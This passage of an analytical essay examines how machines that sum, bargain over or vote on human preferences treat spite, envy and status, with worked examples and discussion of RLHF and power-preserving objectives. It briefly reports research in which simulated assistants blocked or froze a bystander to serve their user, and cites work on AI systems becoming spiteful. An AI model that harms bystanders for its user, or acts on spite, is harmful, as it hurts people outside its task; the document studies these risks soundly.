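Suppose eleven people each have a coefficient of −0.1 towards Alice's well-being. None of them would give up more than a tenth of a unit of their own well-being to make her lose one. But in the sum of everyone's utilities, her well-being has a weight of 1 − 11 × 0.1, or −0.1. If the machine takes ten units of well-being from her and gives them to nobody, her utility falls by 10 and each of the other eleven utilities rises by 1, so the total rises by 1.

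Ten such people would bring her weight to zero. In general, hostility of strength h makes someone's weight negative once more than 1/h people share it. In a city of a million people, a shared dislike too faint for anyone to act on would be enough to make a person's weight negative.

Moral philosophers raised the same worry long before assistance games. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a minority was present upset them, and argued that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, replied that such cases are unrealistic, since no actual Nazi had desires intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires need not be intense, because we can always imagine more Nazis and fewer victims.

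In Russell's model, Hare is right about a lone hater, whose satisfaction outweighs a victim's suffering only if the hater's coefficient is below −1. Chang is also right that many haters can make up for weaker hatred. The number of victims makes no difference by itself, because each hater has a separate coefficient towards each victim, so harming two victims instead of one doubles both the suffering and the satisfaction. But if the victims care about one another, each additional member of their group adds weight to the suffering of all the others, so a small minority has less protection.

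Chang also points out that prejudice can tip the balance in ordinary decisions, such as whether to adopt a discriminatory law. It can tip a machine's decisions too. If three colleagues each have a coefficient of −0.1 towards Alice, her weight is 0.7. She would wait longer for the machine's help than a colleague nobody disliked, even though the machine would not set out to harm her.

One reason to doubt the result is that the coefficients stay fixed however badly Alice is doing. People who enjoy a successful rival's setbacks may feel sorry for the same person once she is doing badly. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people are hostile only towards someone who has more than they do. With such preferences, the machine would have no reason to push Alice below the others, though it might still bring her down to their level.

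### Status

A simple linear way to write a status-based preference is

U_i = w_i + k_i (w_i − the average well-being of everyone else)

where k_i measures how much person i cares about standing above the rest. For two people, k is the same as Russell's E + P with no caring term. Adding up these utilities gives person j's well-being a weight of

1 + k_j − the average k of the others

If everyone has the same k, every weight is 1. The pleasure of people above the average exactly offsets the displeasure of those below it, and the machine acts as if nobody cared about status.

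Adding up utilities can be useful when people compete for status. Suppose Alice and Bob can each work overtime, losing one unit of well-being, to buy a more impressive car. The car's status raises its owner's well-being by 2 and lowers the other person's by 2. Each is better off buying, whatever the other does, but if both buy, each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had. The status terms cancel in the sum, leaving only the loss from overtime, so a machine that maximizes the sum and can decide for both of them would have neither buy.

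The terms no longer cancel when some people care about status more than others. If Alice has a k of 1 and Bob has a k of 0.2, their weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the machine gives her nine of the ten units. In a larger group, if ten people have a k of 1 and an eleventh has a k of 0, each of the ten gets a weight of 1.1 and the eleventh gets zero. The machine would then help the eleventh only as a side effect of helping someone else. The weights always average 1, so in this model status-seeking only moves the machine's help from one person to another.

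Preferences about rank behave in much the same way. If everyone gains the same amount r for each person below them, the total is the same whoever is on top, provided there are no ties. If people differ in r, rank adds the most to the total when those with the highest r are at the top. A tie between two people removes r from the total, because neither is below the other. So when dividing ten units between two people, the machine would give one slightly more than 5 and the other slightly less instead of treating them equally.

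### Envy without pride

The cancellation depends on people enjoying being ahead as much as they dislike being behind. Suppose instead that people suffer when they are behind but feel nothing when they are ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula with β set to zero. Their envy coefficient is α. Compare an outcome in which Alice's well-being is 10 and Bob's is 5 with one in which both have 4:

- At (10, 5), Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is 5 − 5α, so the total is 15 − 5α.
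- At (4, 4), nobody is behind, so the total is 8.

The machine chooses (4, 4) once α is above 1.4, even though both people's own lives go worse. Economists and philosophers call this levelling down. Bob wants it at any α above 0.2, because losing one unit bothers him less than seeing Alice five ahead. The threshold for the sum is higher because it also counts the six units Alice loses. Fehr and Schmidt's example of a very envious person has an α of 4, well above 1.4.

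If Alice enjoyed being ahead, with a pride coefficient of p, the total at (10, 5) would be 15 − 5(α − p). Her pride would offset Bob's envy, and if the two were equally strong, they would cancel and the machine would choose the outcome with more well-being. Removing pride from the sum to make the machine more humane, while leaving envy in, would therefore make levelling down more likely.

People who object to inequality on principle can have the same effect. Russell mentions models in which some individuals would accept a lower total to avoid severe inequality, while others would prefer that nobody had views about inequality at all. Suppose ten onlookers with no stake in the outcome each lose 0.15 for every unit of the gap between Alice and Bob. At (10, 5) they lose 7.5 in total. Levelling down to (4, 4) destroys only seven units of well-being, so the machine would choose it even if Bob felt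 no envy.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

All these results depend on the scale the machine uses to measure each person's utility. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a paper on training AI systems with feedback from several parties, notes that moving the zero on a person's scale doesn't change how a sum ranks the outcomes. Changing the size of the units can. If the machine doubles all of Bob's utilities, his wishes count twice as much. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example of a game in which rescaling one player's utility changes how inefficient selfish play appears when utilities are added, but not when they are multiplied.

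In an endnote, Russell suggests a possible common scale on which immediate death is 0 and a maximally happy life is 1. Suppose each person's well-being already runs from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. Feelings about other people widen the range of overall utility. Kind Bob's utility runs from 0 to 1.5, and spiteful Bob's from −0.5 to 1. In both cases, the machine must divide Bob's utility by 1.5 to put it on the same scale as an indifferent Alice's.

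The table applies the resulting weights to the division of ten units, treating it as one small decision within those whole lives.

| Attitudes | Plain sum: Alice, Bob | After rescaling: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both indifferent | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Bob cares about Alice (0.5) | 6, 4 | 6.67, 3.33 |
| Bob is spiteful towards Alice (−0.5) | 3.33, 6.67 | 5, 5 |
| Alice cares more about status (k of 1 against 0.2) | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

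Between two people who are each indifferent or hostile, rescaling always produces an equal split. Bob's weight on himself and the size of his hostile weight on Alice must now add up to 1, so he gains nothing from hostility, which lowers his own weight by as much as it lowers hers. Kindness now disadvantages him more, because any weight he puts on Alice comes out of the weight he puts on himself. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) builds in this trade-off by requiring each person's weights to add up to 1, and compares caring about one's neighbours to delegating part of one's vote to them.

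Rescaling helps a person less when many people dislike them. When eleven people each give Alice a weight of −0.1, rescaling shrinks each hostile weight in size from 0.1 to 1/11, which raises Alice's total weight from −0.1 to zero. A twelfth hostile person would make it negative again. The effect is much larger in the group of ten status-seekers, where it reverses the ranking. The person with no interest in status rises from a weight of zero to 0.67, and each of the others drops from 1.1 to 0.37.

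When the machine rescales utilities before adding them, whether it levels down depends on who is envious. If Alice and Bob have the same α, it divides both utilities by the same number, so it still chooses (4, 4) over (10, 5) only when α is above 1.4. If only Bob is envious, rescaling reduces the weight of his envy so much that (4, 4) never beats (10, 5).

One argument for rescaling is that nobody should get a larger say by having stronger feelings about other people. Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which Russell discusses, is an extreme version of the problem, someone whose pleasures and pains are so intense that maximising the sum of utilities would give them everyone else's resources. But rescaling also affects people whose feelings deserve sympathy. If a father worries about his sick child, his own toothache would count for less than a childless neighbour's, because his love for the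 child takes up part of his scale.

Russell suspects that people's utility scales do differ, though usually not by very large factors, and thinks machines could learn about these differences from behaviour and neuroscience. If he is right, rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would sometimes discard information about who has more at stake.

### Mutual spite

Now suppose that well-being equals the number of units a person has, and that Alice and Bob each have a coefficient of −1 towards the other. Alice's utility is w_A − w_B and Bob's is w_B − w_A, so the sum is always zero. A machine that maximises this sum is indifferent between feeding them both and letting them both starve.

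If each person puts a weight of −2 on the other's units, their utilities add up to −(w_A + w_B), so the machine maximizes the sum by leaving them both with nothing. For example, if each has 5 units, each has a utility of 5 − 2 × 5 = −5. If each has nothing, each has a utility of 0.

Adding is only part of the problem. Alice and Bob both prefer (0, 0) to (5, 5), so the Pareto axiom in Harsanyi's theorem favors the outcome that leaves both with nothing, whatever weights are chosen. Even the weaker version that Chang describes, which applies only when everyone prefers one outcome to the other, is enough here. It ranks (0, 0) above every outcome in which each person has something and neither has as much as twice what the other has. It doesn't rank (0, 0) above more lopsided outcomes, because the person who is ahead prefers them, but the sum does.

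Rescaling cannot help, since it leaves each person's ranking of the outcomes unchanged. But status-seeking alone never leads two people to this point. They would have to want each other to do badly for its own sake. When two status-seekers are level, the status term is zero and each person's utility is just their own well-being, so both prefer (5, 5) however much they care about being ahead.

In a larger group, much milder feelings produce the same result. Suppose twelve neighbours each have a coefficient of −0.1 towards each of the others. If all of them have the same well-being w, each has a utility of w − 1.1w, or −0.1w, so all twelve would prefer to lose everything together. This is hard to believe of people who would give up very little to harm one another. It suggests that a person's general ill will should be spread across the group, as the status formula does by using an average,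 instead of growing with every new neighbour. Averaging would not change the result for two people who really do have coefficients of −2.

Someone might defend the machine's choice on the grounds that it has no right to overrule the only two people affected. Chang quotes Sen, a critic of the Pareto principle, conceding that there is something central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that violating the principle makes everybody worse off. In this example, though, "worse off" means having lower overall utility. Giving Alice and Bob 5 units each would leave them both less satisfied but fed. Any rule that follows their unanimous preferences must choose (0, 0) over (5, 5), whether it adds their utilities or combines them in some other way.

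## Other ways of combining interests: the worst-off, bargaining, voting and power

A designer who dislikes how adding up utilities treats hostility can choose another rule. The 2020 papers mention one alternative, the worst-off rule, and bargaining theory offers another. A machine could also let people vote, or ignore their wishes and consider only what they are able to do. Except where a source is named, the calculations below follow from the definitions of these rules and are not published results.

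### Three rules and ten units

Suppose the machine again has ten units to divide, but each person's well-being now simply equals their share. Alice is indifferent to Bob, and Bob has a coefficient of −0.5 towards her. If Alice gets x units, their utilities are

U_A = x

U_B = (10 − x) − 0.5x = 10 − 1.5x

*The sum* is 10 − 0.5x, which falls with every unit Alice receives, so Bob gets all ten. In the earlier version, Alice kept a third of the units because each extra unit mattered less than the one before. Here nothing offsets the lower weight on her well-being, so any negative coefficient would give Bob everything.

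*The Nash bargaining solution* starts from the disagreement point, which is the utility each person would get if they failed to agree. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines the solution as the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point while leaving nobody below it. If nobody receives anything without an agreement, both disagreement utilities are zero and the machine maximises x(10 − 1.5x). The slope, 10 − 3x, is zero at x = 3.33, so Bob gets 6.67.

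*The worst-off rule* maximises the lower of the two utilities. Giving Alice more raises her utility and lowers Bob's, so the lower utility is highest when the two are equal. Setting x = 10 − 1.5x gives x = 4, so Alice gets 4 and Bob gets 6.

If Bob were indifferent to Alice, the Nash product and the worst-off rule would each give him 5. Spite therefore gets him an extra 1.67 units under the Nash product and 1 unit under the worst-off rule. Under the worst-off rule, he gains because his spite makes him unhappy. At an equal split, Alice's utility is 5 and his is only 2.5, so the machine treats him as the needier of the two, although their lives are going equally well. Under the Nash product, he gains because every unit that goes to Alice lowers his utility by 1.5 instead of 1.

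The table shows Bob's share for other attitudes. Alice is indifferent to him throughout.

| Bob's attitude to Alice | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about her (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Indifferent | Any split | 5 | 5 |
| Spiteful (−0.5) | 10 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Very spiteful (−2) | 10 | 8.33 | 7.5 |
| Envious and proud (E + P = 1) | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |

The last row shows that status and spite have different effects under the worst-off rule. Bob's status term is zero at an equal split, so the rule keeps that split however much he cares about status. The Nash product doesn't distinguish the two, because multiplying someone's utility by a positive number never changes the Nash solution, and an envious and proud Bob with E + P = 1 has twice the utility of a spiteful Bob with a coefficient of −0.5.

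Because of this indifference to scale, a machine that uses the Nash product doesn't have to put people's utilities on a common scale. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it is one of four properties that together single out the Nash solution. The others are that no alternative is better for everyone, that people in identical positions get the same, and that removing options nobody would have chosen makes no difference. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another bargaining rule, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. In this example it also gives Bob 6.67.

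The three rules differ more when many people share a mild dislike. Suppose Alice and eleven other people divide 120 units, and each of the others has a coefficient of −0.1 towards her. An equal split would give her 10.

- The sum puts a weight of −0.1 on her well-being and gives her nothing.
- The Nash product gives her 4.76. Each unit she receives costs the group one unit of goods plus 1.1 units of annoyance, so the machine treats her as 2.1 times as expensive to please as anyone else.
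- The worst-off rule gives her 9.16. It only has to bring her utility level with that of each of the others, and it never adds their annoyance together.

However, the worst-off rule is sometimes more harmful than the others. Suppose Alice and Bob already have 5 units each, and the machine can only destroy some of Alice's. If Bob's coefficient is −0.5, his utility is 2.5. Destroying 1.67 of Alice's units makes both utilities 3.33, which raises the lower one, so the worst-off rule requires it. The rule would require some destruction at any negative coefficient. Maximizing the Nash product with disagreement utilities of zero would require it only if the coefficient were below −0.5, and maximizing the sum only if it were below −1. If the disagreement point were what the two already have, the Nash solution would never allow destruction, because Alice would end up below that point.

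### Disagreement and threats

The Nash solution depends heavily on what happens if people fail to agree. Suppose Alice and Bob would each have 2 units without the machine, and would have 10 units to share with its help. Bob's disagreement utility is then 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and Alice's is 2. The product (x − 2)(9 − 1.5x) is largest at x = 4, so Alice gets more than the 3.33 she got when disagreement would leave both with nothing.

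Maximising the sum would still give her nothing, which is worse for her than refusing to take part. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* explains that people don't usually regard maximising the sum as a bargaining solution because it can leave someone with less than they could have had without any agreement.

Suppose that, if the talks fail, Bob can burn Alice's 2 units by giving up half a unit of his own. If Bob were indifferent to her, he would rather keep his 2 units than end up with 1.5, so Alice could ignore the threat and would get 5 units. But a spiteful Bob has a utility of 1.5 if he burns her units and 1 if he doesn't, so he would carry out the threat, and Alice knows it. The disagreement utilities become 0 for her and 1.5 for him, and her share under the Nash solution falls from 4 units to 2.83.

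An indifferent Bob could gain in the same way if he could commit in advance to burning her units, which would reduce Alice's share from 5 to 4.25. Spite makes the commitment unnecessary. The ultimatum game shows the same effect with no machine involved. *The pursuit of happiness* observes that a proposer who knows the responder is spiteful can foresee that he will reject a tiny offer. With ten units at stake and a coefficient of −0.5, Bob would reject anything below 3.33, so a well-informed Alice would have to offer him at least that much.

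Hostility can therefore benefit a player even when only material payoffs count. *On the Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Kockesen, Ok and Sethi) identifies conditions under which players who care about their payoffs relative to others' earn more than players who care only about their own. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) discusses the risk that AI systems themselves become spiteful and how this could lead to catastrophic conflict.

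Unlike ordinary negotiators, a machine's designer can defend against threats by deciding what counts as disagreement. If the machine calculates as though nobody would interfere with anybody else after a breakdown, Alice's 2 units are safe and Bob gains nothing from being able to burn them. He would still get 6 units instead of 5, because his spite remains part of his utility. The assumption may also be hard to enforce if Bob really can burn her units and would rather do so than accept the machine's offer.

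No disagreement point of this kind helps the two bitter enemies with coefficients of −2. If disagreement leaves both with nothing, the bargain fails and the machine hands out nothing, as it does when it maximises the sum under an equal split.

### Voting

A simple majority vote counts which option each person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must choose between two plans, the full plan and the cut. Alice and Bob each get 5 units of well-being under either plan, while Carol gets 5 under the full plan and nothing under the cut. Alice and Bob each have a coefficient of −0.1 towards Carol.

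| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Carol's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 14 |
| Cut | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Alice and Bob vote for the cut, which wins by two votes to one. The full plan wins under the sum, because Alice and Bob's mild dislike lowers Carol's weight only to 0.8. It also wins under the worst-off rule and under the Nash product with disagreement utilities of zero. The vote would go the same way if the coefficients were −0.0001, because Alice and Bob are otherwise unaffected, so even slight malice decides their votes. If they were indifferent and voted by tossing coins, the full plan would win three times out of four.

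Slight goodwill can decide a vote just as slight malice can. If Bob wished Carol even slightly well, he would vote for the full plan and she would win. In a large electorate, this can make voting safer than adding up utilities. The eleven mildly hostile people who can turn a sum against someone would lose a vote to twelve others who wished that person even slightly well, even if that goodwill were too weak to outweigh the hostility in the sum.

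Designers might accept that voting ignores how strongly people feel because this removes an incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that people can gain by exaggerating if a procedure responds to the strength of feeling they report. One remedy is to record only which of two options each person prefers, and to settle each question by vote. This is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences, but it discards the information that would have protected Carol. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider following the preferences of one person picked at random. This too is strategyproof, but here it would choose the cut two times out of three.

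Wojtowicz and colleagues supplement the sum of utilities with a limit on individual harm, measured against a random choice between the options. This limit could protect Carol, who does 2.5 units worse under the cut than under a coin toss. But if the limit applies to overall utility, frustrated malice also counts as a harm. Alice and Bob each get 4.5 from the full plan and 4.75 from a coin toss, so the full plan harms each of them by 0.25. If the machine may not harm anyone, it cannot favour either plan and must toss the coin. A limit of 0.25 or more would allow the full plan.

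### Training on pairwise comparisons

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree about which answers are better, this procedure has to resolve their disagreements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rules RLHF resembles.

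With unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the standard method ranks each answer by its Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Many developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to a single majority label, in which case the method follows the Copeland rule and ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

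The choice between Borda and Copeland matters to Carol. With only two plans, both rules choose the cut. If we add two poorer plans, one giving everyone 4 units and the other 3, Alice and Bob rank the cut first and the full plan second, while Carol ranks the full plan first and the cut last. Borda compares each plan with the other three in each person's ranking, which makes nine comparisons per plan. The cut wins six and the full plan wins seven, so Borda now chooses the full plan. Copeland still chooses the cut, because a majority prefers it to each of the other plans.

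Borda protects Carol here only because the list happens to include plans that she, but not the others, prefers to the cut. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, a related weakness that Halpern and colleagues describe. In this example, slightly worse copies of the full plan would protect Carol just as the two poorer plans do. Whether she is protected could then depend on how many similar harmless answers a language model happened to generate.

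People are also inconsistent, and this can help. A common model of noisy choice, named after Bradley and Terry, makes someone more likely to choose the better option as the difference in utility grows. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that a perfectly consistent choice cannot reveal whether a preference is strong or merely breaks a tie. Under their version of the noisy model, a person prefers x to y with probability

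1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and a higher β means more consistent choices. To apply this to the original two plans, divide everyone's utility by 5. Alice and Bob then prefer the cut by 0.1, and Carol prefers the full plan by 1. If β is 5, Alice and Bob each choose the cut 62 per cent of the time and Carol almost never does, so the cut wins only 42 per cent of all comparisons. If β is 20, it wins 59 per cent. The change comes at a β of about 11. Faint malice is therefore harmless while people are careless about small differences, and decisive once they become consistent enough.

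Gölz and colleagues measure a method's loss by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the best possible average utility and the average the method achieves. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half of β. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that does as well as possible in comparisons with any other policy, achieves this bound. They found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traced this growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model would have produced. Without the mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee.

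These results offer Carol little protection. If people choose consistently, the cut beats each of the other three plans by two votes to one, so Nash learning selects it, while Borda selects the full plan. The average utility is then 1.4 times lower than it could be, and at a β of 20, even the best possible guarantee allows it to be about 10 times lower. Distortion is also measured in overall utility, which includes spite, so a method with no distortion would treat Carol the same way as maximizing the sum would.

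A further step in training can enlarge a small advantage. In the simplest version, the developer multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential of its score. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to recommend either plan, and people choose the cut over the full plan by two to one. At a strength setting of 1, the trained model recommends the cut twice as often as the full plan. At a setting of 10, it recommends the cut about a thousand times as often, even though Alice and Bob barely care which plan it recommends.

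Collecting more information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one are enough to work out the mixture of preferences in a population. A developer could then apply the Nash product or another rule that depends on intensity. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best guarantee for a whole population to every group on a predefined list. However, this requires more data the smaller the smallest group is, so a person whom everyone else dislikes, as a group of one, would be the hardest to protect.

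*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that RLHF developers usually ask people to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. People are therefore not generally voting to hurt each other, and malice can affect the result only by biasing their judgements. But if most of the judges are insensitive to a kind of discrimination, they can still outvote the people it harms, without any malice. For instance, suppose two people find a joke slightly funnier because it humiliates a third. If each of the three compares the joke with an alternative once, it wins by two votes to one, whatever their reasons. The paper suggests giving more say to those most directly affected, or in some cases following whoever objects most strongly. Either approach would let the third person prevail.

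### Counting what people are able to do

All of these rules start from what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a machine that makes no attempt to find out. It tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. Their paper, from August 2025, measures a person's power in four steps:

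1. List the goals that the person could possibly have, each of them an event that the person might want to bring about.
2. For each goal, estimate the probability V that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for human error, other people's behaviour and the machine's own plans.
3. Square these probabilities and add them up to get X. Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2, while someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has an X of 4 × (1/2)², or 1.
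4. Take the logarithm of X to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits.

To combine several people, the machine maximises

−(1/X_1 + 1/X_2 + … + 1/X_N)^η

where η is slightly greater than 1, which discourages the machine from trading power now against power later. The reciprocals make the formula averse to inequality. Suppose Alice has two options and the machine could take one away, leaving her no choice. Her term would rise from 1/2 to 1. If Bob already has at least two options, his term is at most 1/2, so even unlimited power for him could not make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to protect a person's last binary choice in this way.

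They also consider how such a machine would divide resources. If power in bits rises in proportion to resources, it would split them equally, so Alice and Bob would get 5 units each in the ten-unit example. Bob's coefficient makes no difference, because the machine has no estimate of what he wants. He also can't get a larger share by having strong feelings about Alice, because the probability of achieving a goal cannot exceed 1.

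But people can use power to hurt each other. Suppose Alice and Bob work in the same building and each has four options. The machine could give Bob a master key, which would raise his options to eight. One of the new options is to lock Alice out, leaving her with only one. If the machine treats Bob's eight possible goals as equally likely, it assigns a 1/8 chance to him locking her out. Alice can still be sure of achieving one of her goals, and has a 7/8 chance of achieving each of the other three if she tries. Her X falls from 4 to 1 + 3 × (7/8)², or about 3.3. The sum of the reciprocals falls from 0.5 to 0.43, so the machine favours giving Bob the key.

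If Bob is spiteful enough, he will certainly lock her out. Her X would then be 1 and the sum of the reciprocals would be 1.125, far worse than before. The machine would have withheld the key if it had put the chance of a lockout above about a quarter, but it deliberately ignores the information it needed to predict one. It therefore gives Bob the means to carry out his hostile wish, though it does not carry out the wish itself.

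Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, expect their machine to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality. The key example agrees with this when the harm is likely enough. But they don't analyze the prediction formally, and they say they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power. The experiment in their 2025 paper doesn't test the prediction either, because it included only one simulated person. In all five training runs, the machine learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside in a small simulated grid.

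### When helping one person weakens another

Power can shift from one person to another even if nobody is hostile. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that serves one person, the user, who shares a space with someone else, the bystander. They measured each person's "empowerment", which is how much information a person's actions carry about where that person will be a few steps later. Someone who ends up in the same place whatever they do has no empowerment.

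Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The simulated user and bystander each pursued their own goals, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant was trained either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts for each type of assistant.

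| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, or narrowed a passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when trained on the user's inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant trained to empower the user assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

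They also tried a joint objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. This preliminary test used a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant that optimised only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached goals more often and the user less often.

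A joint objective of this kind also allows more exchanges in which one person gains power and another loses it than Heitzig and Potham's formula does. When people choose freely among outcomes that are certain, both measure power as the logarithm of the number of options. If Alice drops from two options to one while Bob goes from four to nine, she loses one bit and he gains slightly more than one. The sum therefore rises, but Heitzig and Potham's formula would reject the exchange.

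None of the simulated people in these experiments were spiteful, but the results suggest how an assistant would behave if its user were. If the user wanted to trap the bystander, an assistant that inferred and pursued the user's goal would directly help. An assistant that only increased the user's empowerment would not adopt that goal, but it might clear the user's path to the bystander or leave the bystander in the corner. An assistant with the joint objective would have a reason to protect the bystander's options, but no reason to notice that the user intended to remove them.

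Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest a compromise in which the machine gradually learns which goals people actually have and gives those goals more weight. In the master key example, the machine could then foresee that Bob would lock Alice out, which counts against giving him the key. But it would also give more weight to his ability to achieve his actual goals, including locking her out, which counts in favor of giving it to him.

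## Can a machine tell spite from behaviour?

In the master key example, the machine could have protected Alice only by knowing that Bob would lock her out. A machine that adds up utilities, or bargains over them, also needs to know how people feel about each other, and in an assistance game it has to learn this mainly from what they do. But Russell points out that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him can behave just like an Alice who cares only a little and feels no envy.

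### Two Alices who make the same choices

Russell states the problem in words, and his formula for envy and pride lets us put numbers on it. Suppose the first Alice has a caring coefficient of 0.6, and her envy and pride add up to 0.4. The second Alice has no envy or pride and a coefficient of one seventh, or 0.143. Their utilities are

First Alice: 1.4w_A + 0.2w_B

Second Alice: w_A + 0.143w_B

The first utility is 1.4 times the second, so the two women always make the same choices. Each would give up one unit to bring Bob eight, but neither would do it to bring him six. They also choose alike between gambles, because the factor of 1.4 applies to every expected value. If the formula is right, the machine could not learn which Alice it was serving from any number of choices about Bob.

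The difference matters if the machine gives no weight to envy and pride, because removing them leaves the first Alice with a coefficient of 0.6 on Bob's well-being and the second with 0.143. Suppose the machine divides ten units between Alice and Bob, each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share, and Bob is indifferent to Alice. The machine should then give Bob 6.15 units with the first Alice and 5.33 with the second. A machine that keeps the envy but rescales everyone's utility to the same range avoids the problem, because it uses only the ratio of Alice's two weights.

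In general, if k is the coefficient that Alice's choices seem to show, and s is the sum of her envy and pride, her real caring coefficient is

c = k + s(1 + k)

If the machine assumes more envy, it must also assume more care. The table shows this for someone who would pay up to 20 cents to destroy a dollar of Bob's, so k is −0.2.

| Envy plus pride | Caring coefficient | What Alice is like |
|---|---|---|
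| 0 | −0.2 | Spiteful, with no interest in status |
| 0.25 | 0 | Indifferent to Bob, but wants to be ahead of him |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Fond of Bob, but wants even more to be ahead of him |

### Evidence that could break the tie

Alice's treatment of strangers could help the machine tell the two Alices apart. Suppose she envies everyone equally and doesn't otherwise care about strangers. Towards a stranger, the first Alice has an apparent coefficient of −0.4/1.4, or about −0.29, so she would pay 20 cents to cost him a dollar. The second would pay nothing. Once the machine has inferred s from how she treats the stranger, it can use the formula above to recover 0.6 for Bob. But if Alice envies Bob more than she envies strangers, the machine will underestimate both her envy of him and her care for him.

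The machine could also compare what Alice does when she is behind Bob with what she does when she is ahead. This doesn't help under Russell's formula, where envy and pride have the same effect whether she is ahead or behind. But suppose envy affects her only when she is behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and she takes no pleasure in being ahead. The first Alice then has an apparent coefficient of 0.143 when she is behind and 0.6 when she is ahead, while the second has 0.143 in both cases. If the first Alice is as proud as she is envious, the comparison again can't distinguish her from the second.

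This comparison also requires the machine to measure well-being, not just money. If well-being is the logarithm of income and Bob earns half as much as Alice, a dollar is worth twice as much to him as to her. Even the second Alice would seem to care twice as much about his dollars as she does when they earn the same. A machine that measured only money could wrongly conclude that she envies him whenever she isn't ahead.

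Choices in which Alice gives something up to change only Bob's outcome can distinguish hostility from greed, though not care from envy. A greedy Alice has no reason to pay to make Bob worse off. If she would pay 20 cents but not 30 to destroy a dollar of his, her apparent coefficient lies between −0.2 and −0.3. This assumes that she understands the choice and expects no later benefit from it, such as a reputation for toughness.

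The machine could ask Alice why she did something. Her answer would be reliable only if she knew her own motives and reported them honestly, and people often have reasons to hide hostile ones.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists have run many experiments in which people can pay to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, studied 116 people at Warwick University in groups of four. Players first bet money over ten rounds. Two of the four received larger allowances and an extra gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. After the betting, these players had about £11 each and the others had about £6. Each player could then anonymously destroy the others' money, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound, depending on the session. Although nobody could gain money by it, 62.5 per cent of players destroyed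 someone else's money, and on average players lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings.

The share of players who burned had no clear relation to the price. Only the average amount changed, falling from £5.64 at the lower prices to £3.15 at 25 pence. If these players were simply spiteful, fewer would have burned as the price rose, and a machine could infer their coefficients from the prices at which they burned. Anyone who burned at 25 pence, for example, would have a coefficient below −0.25.

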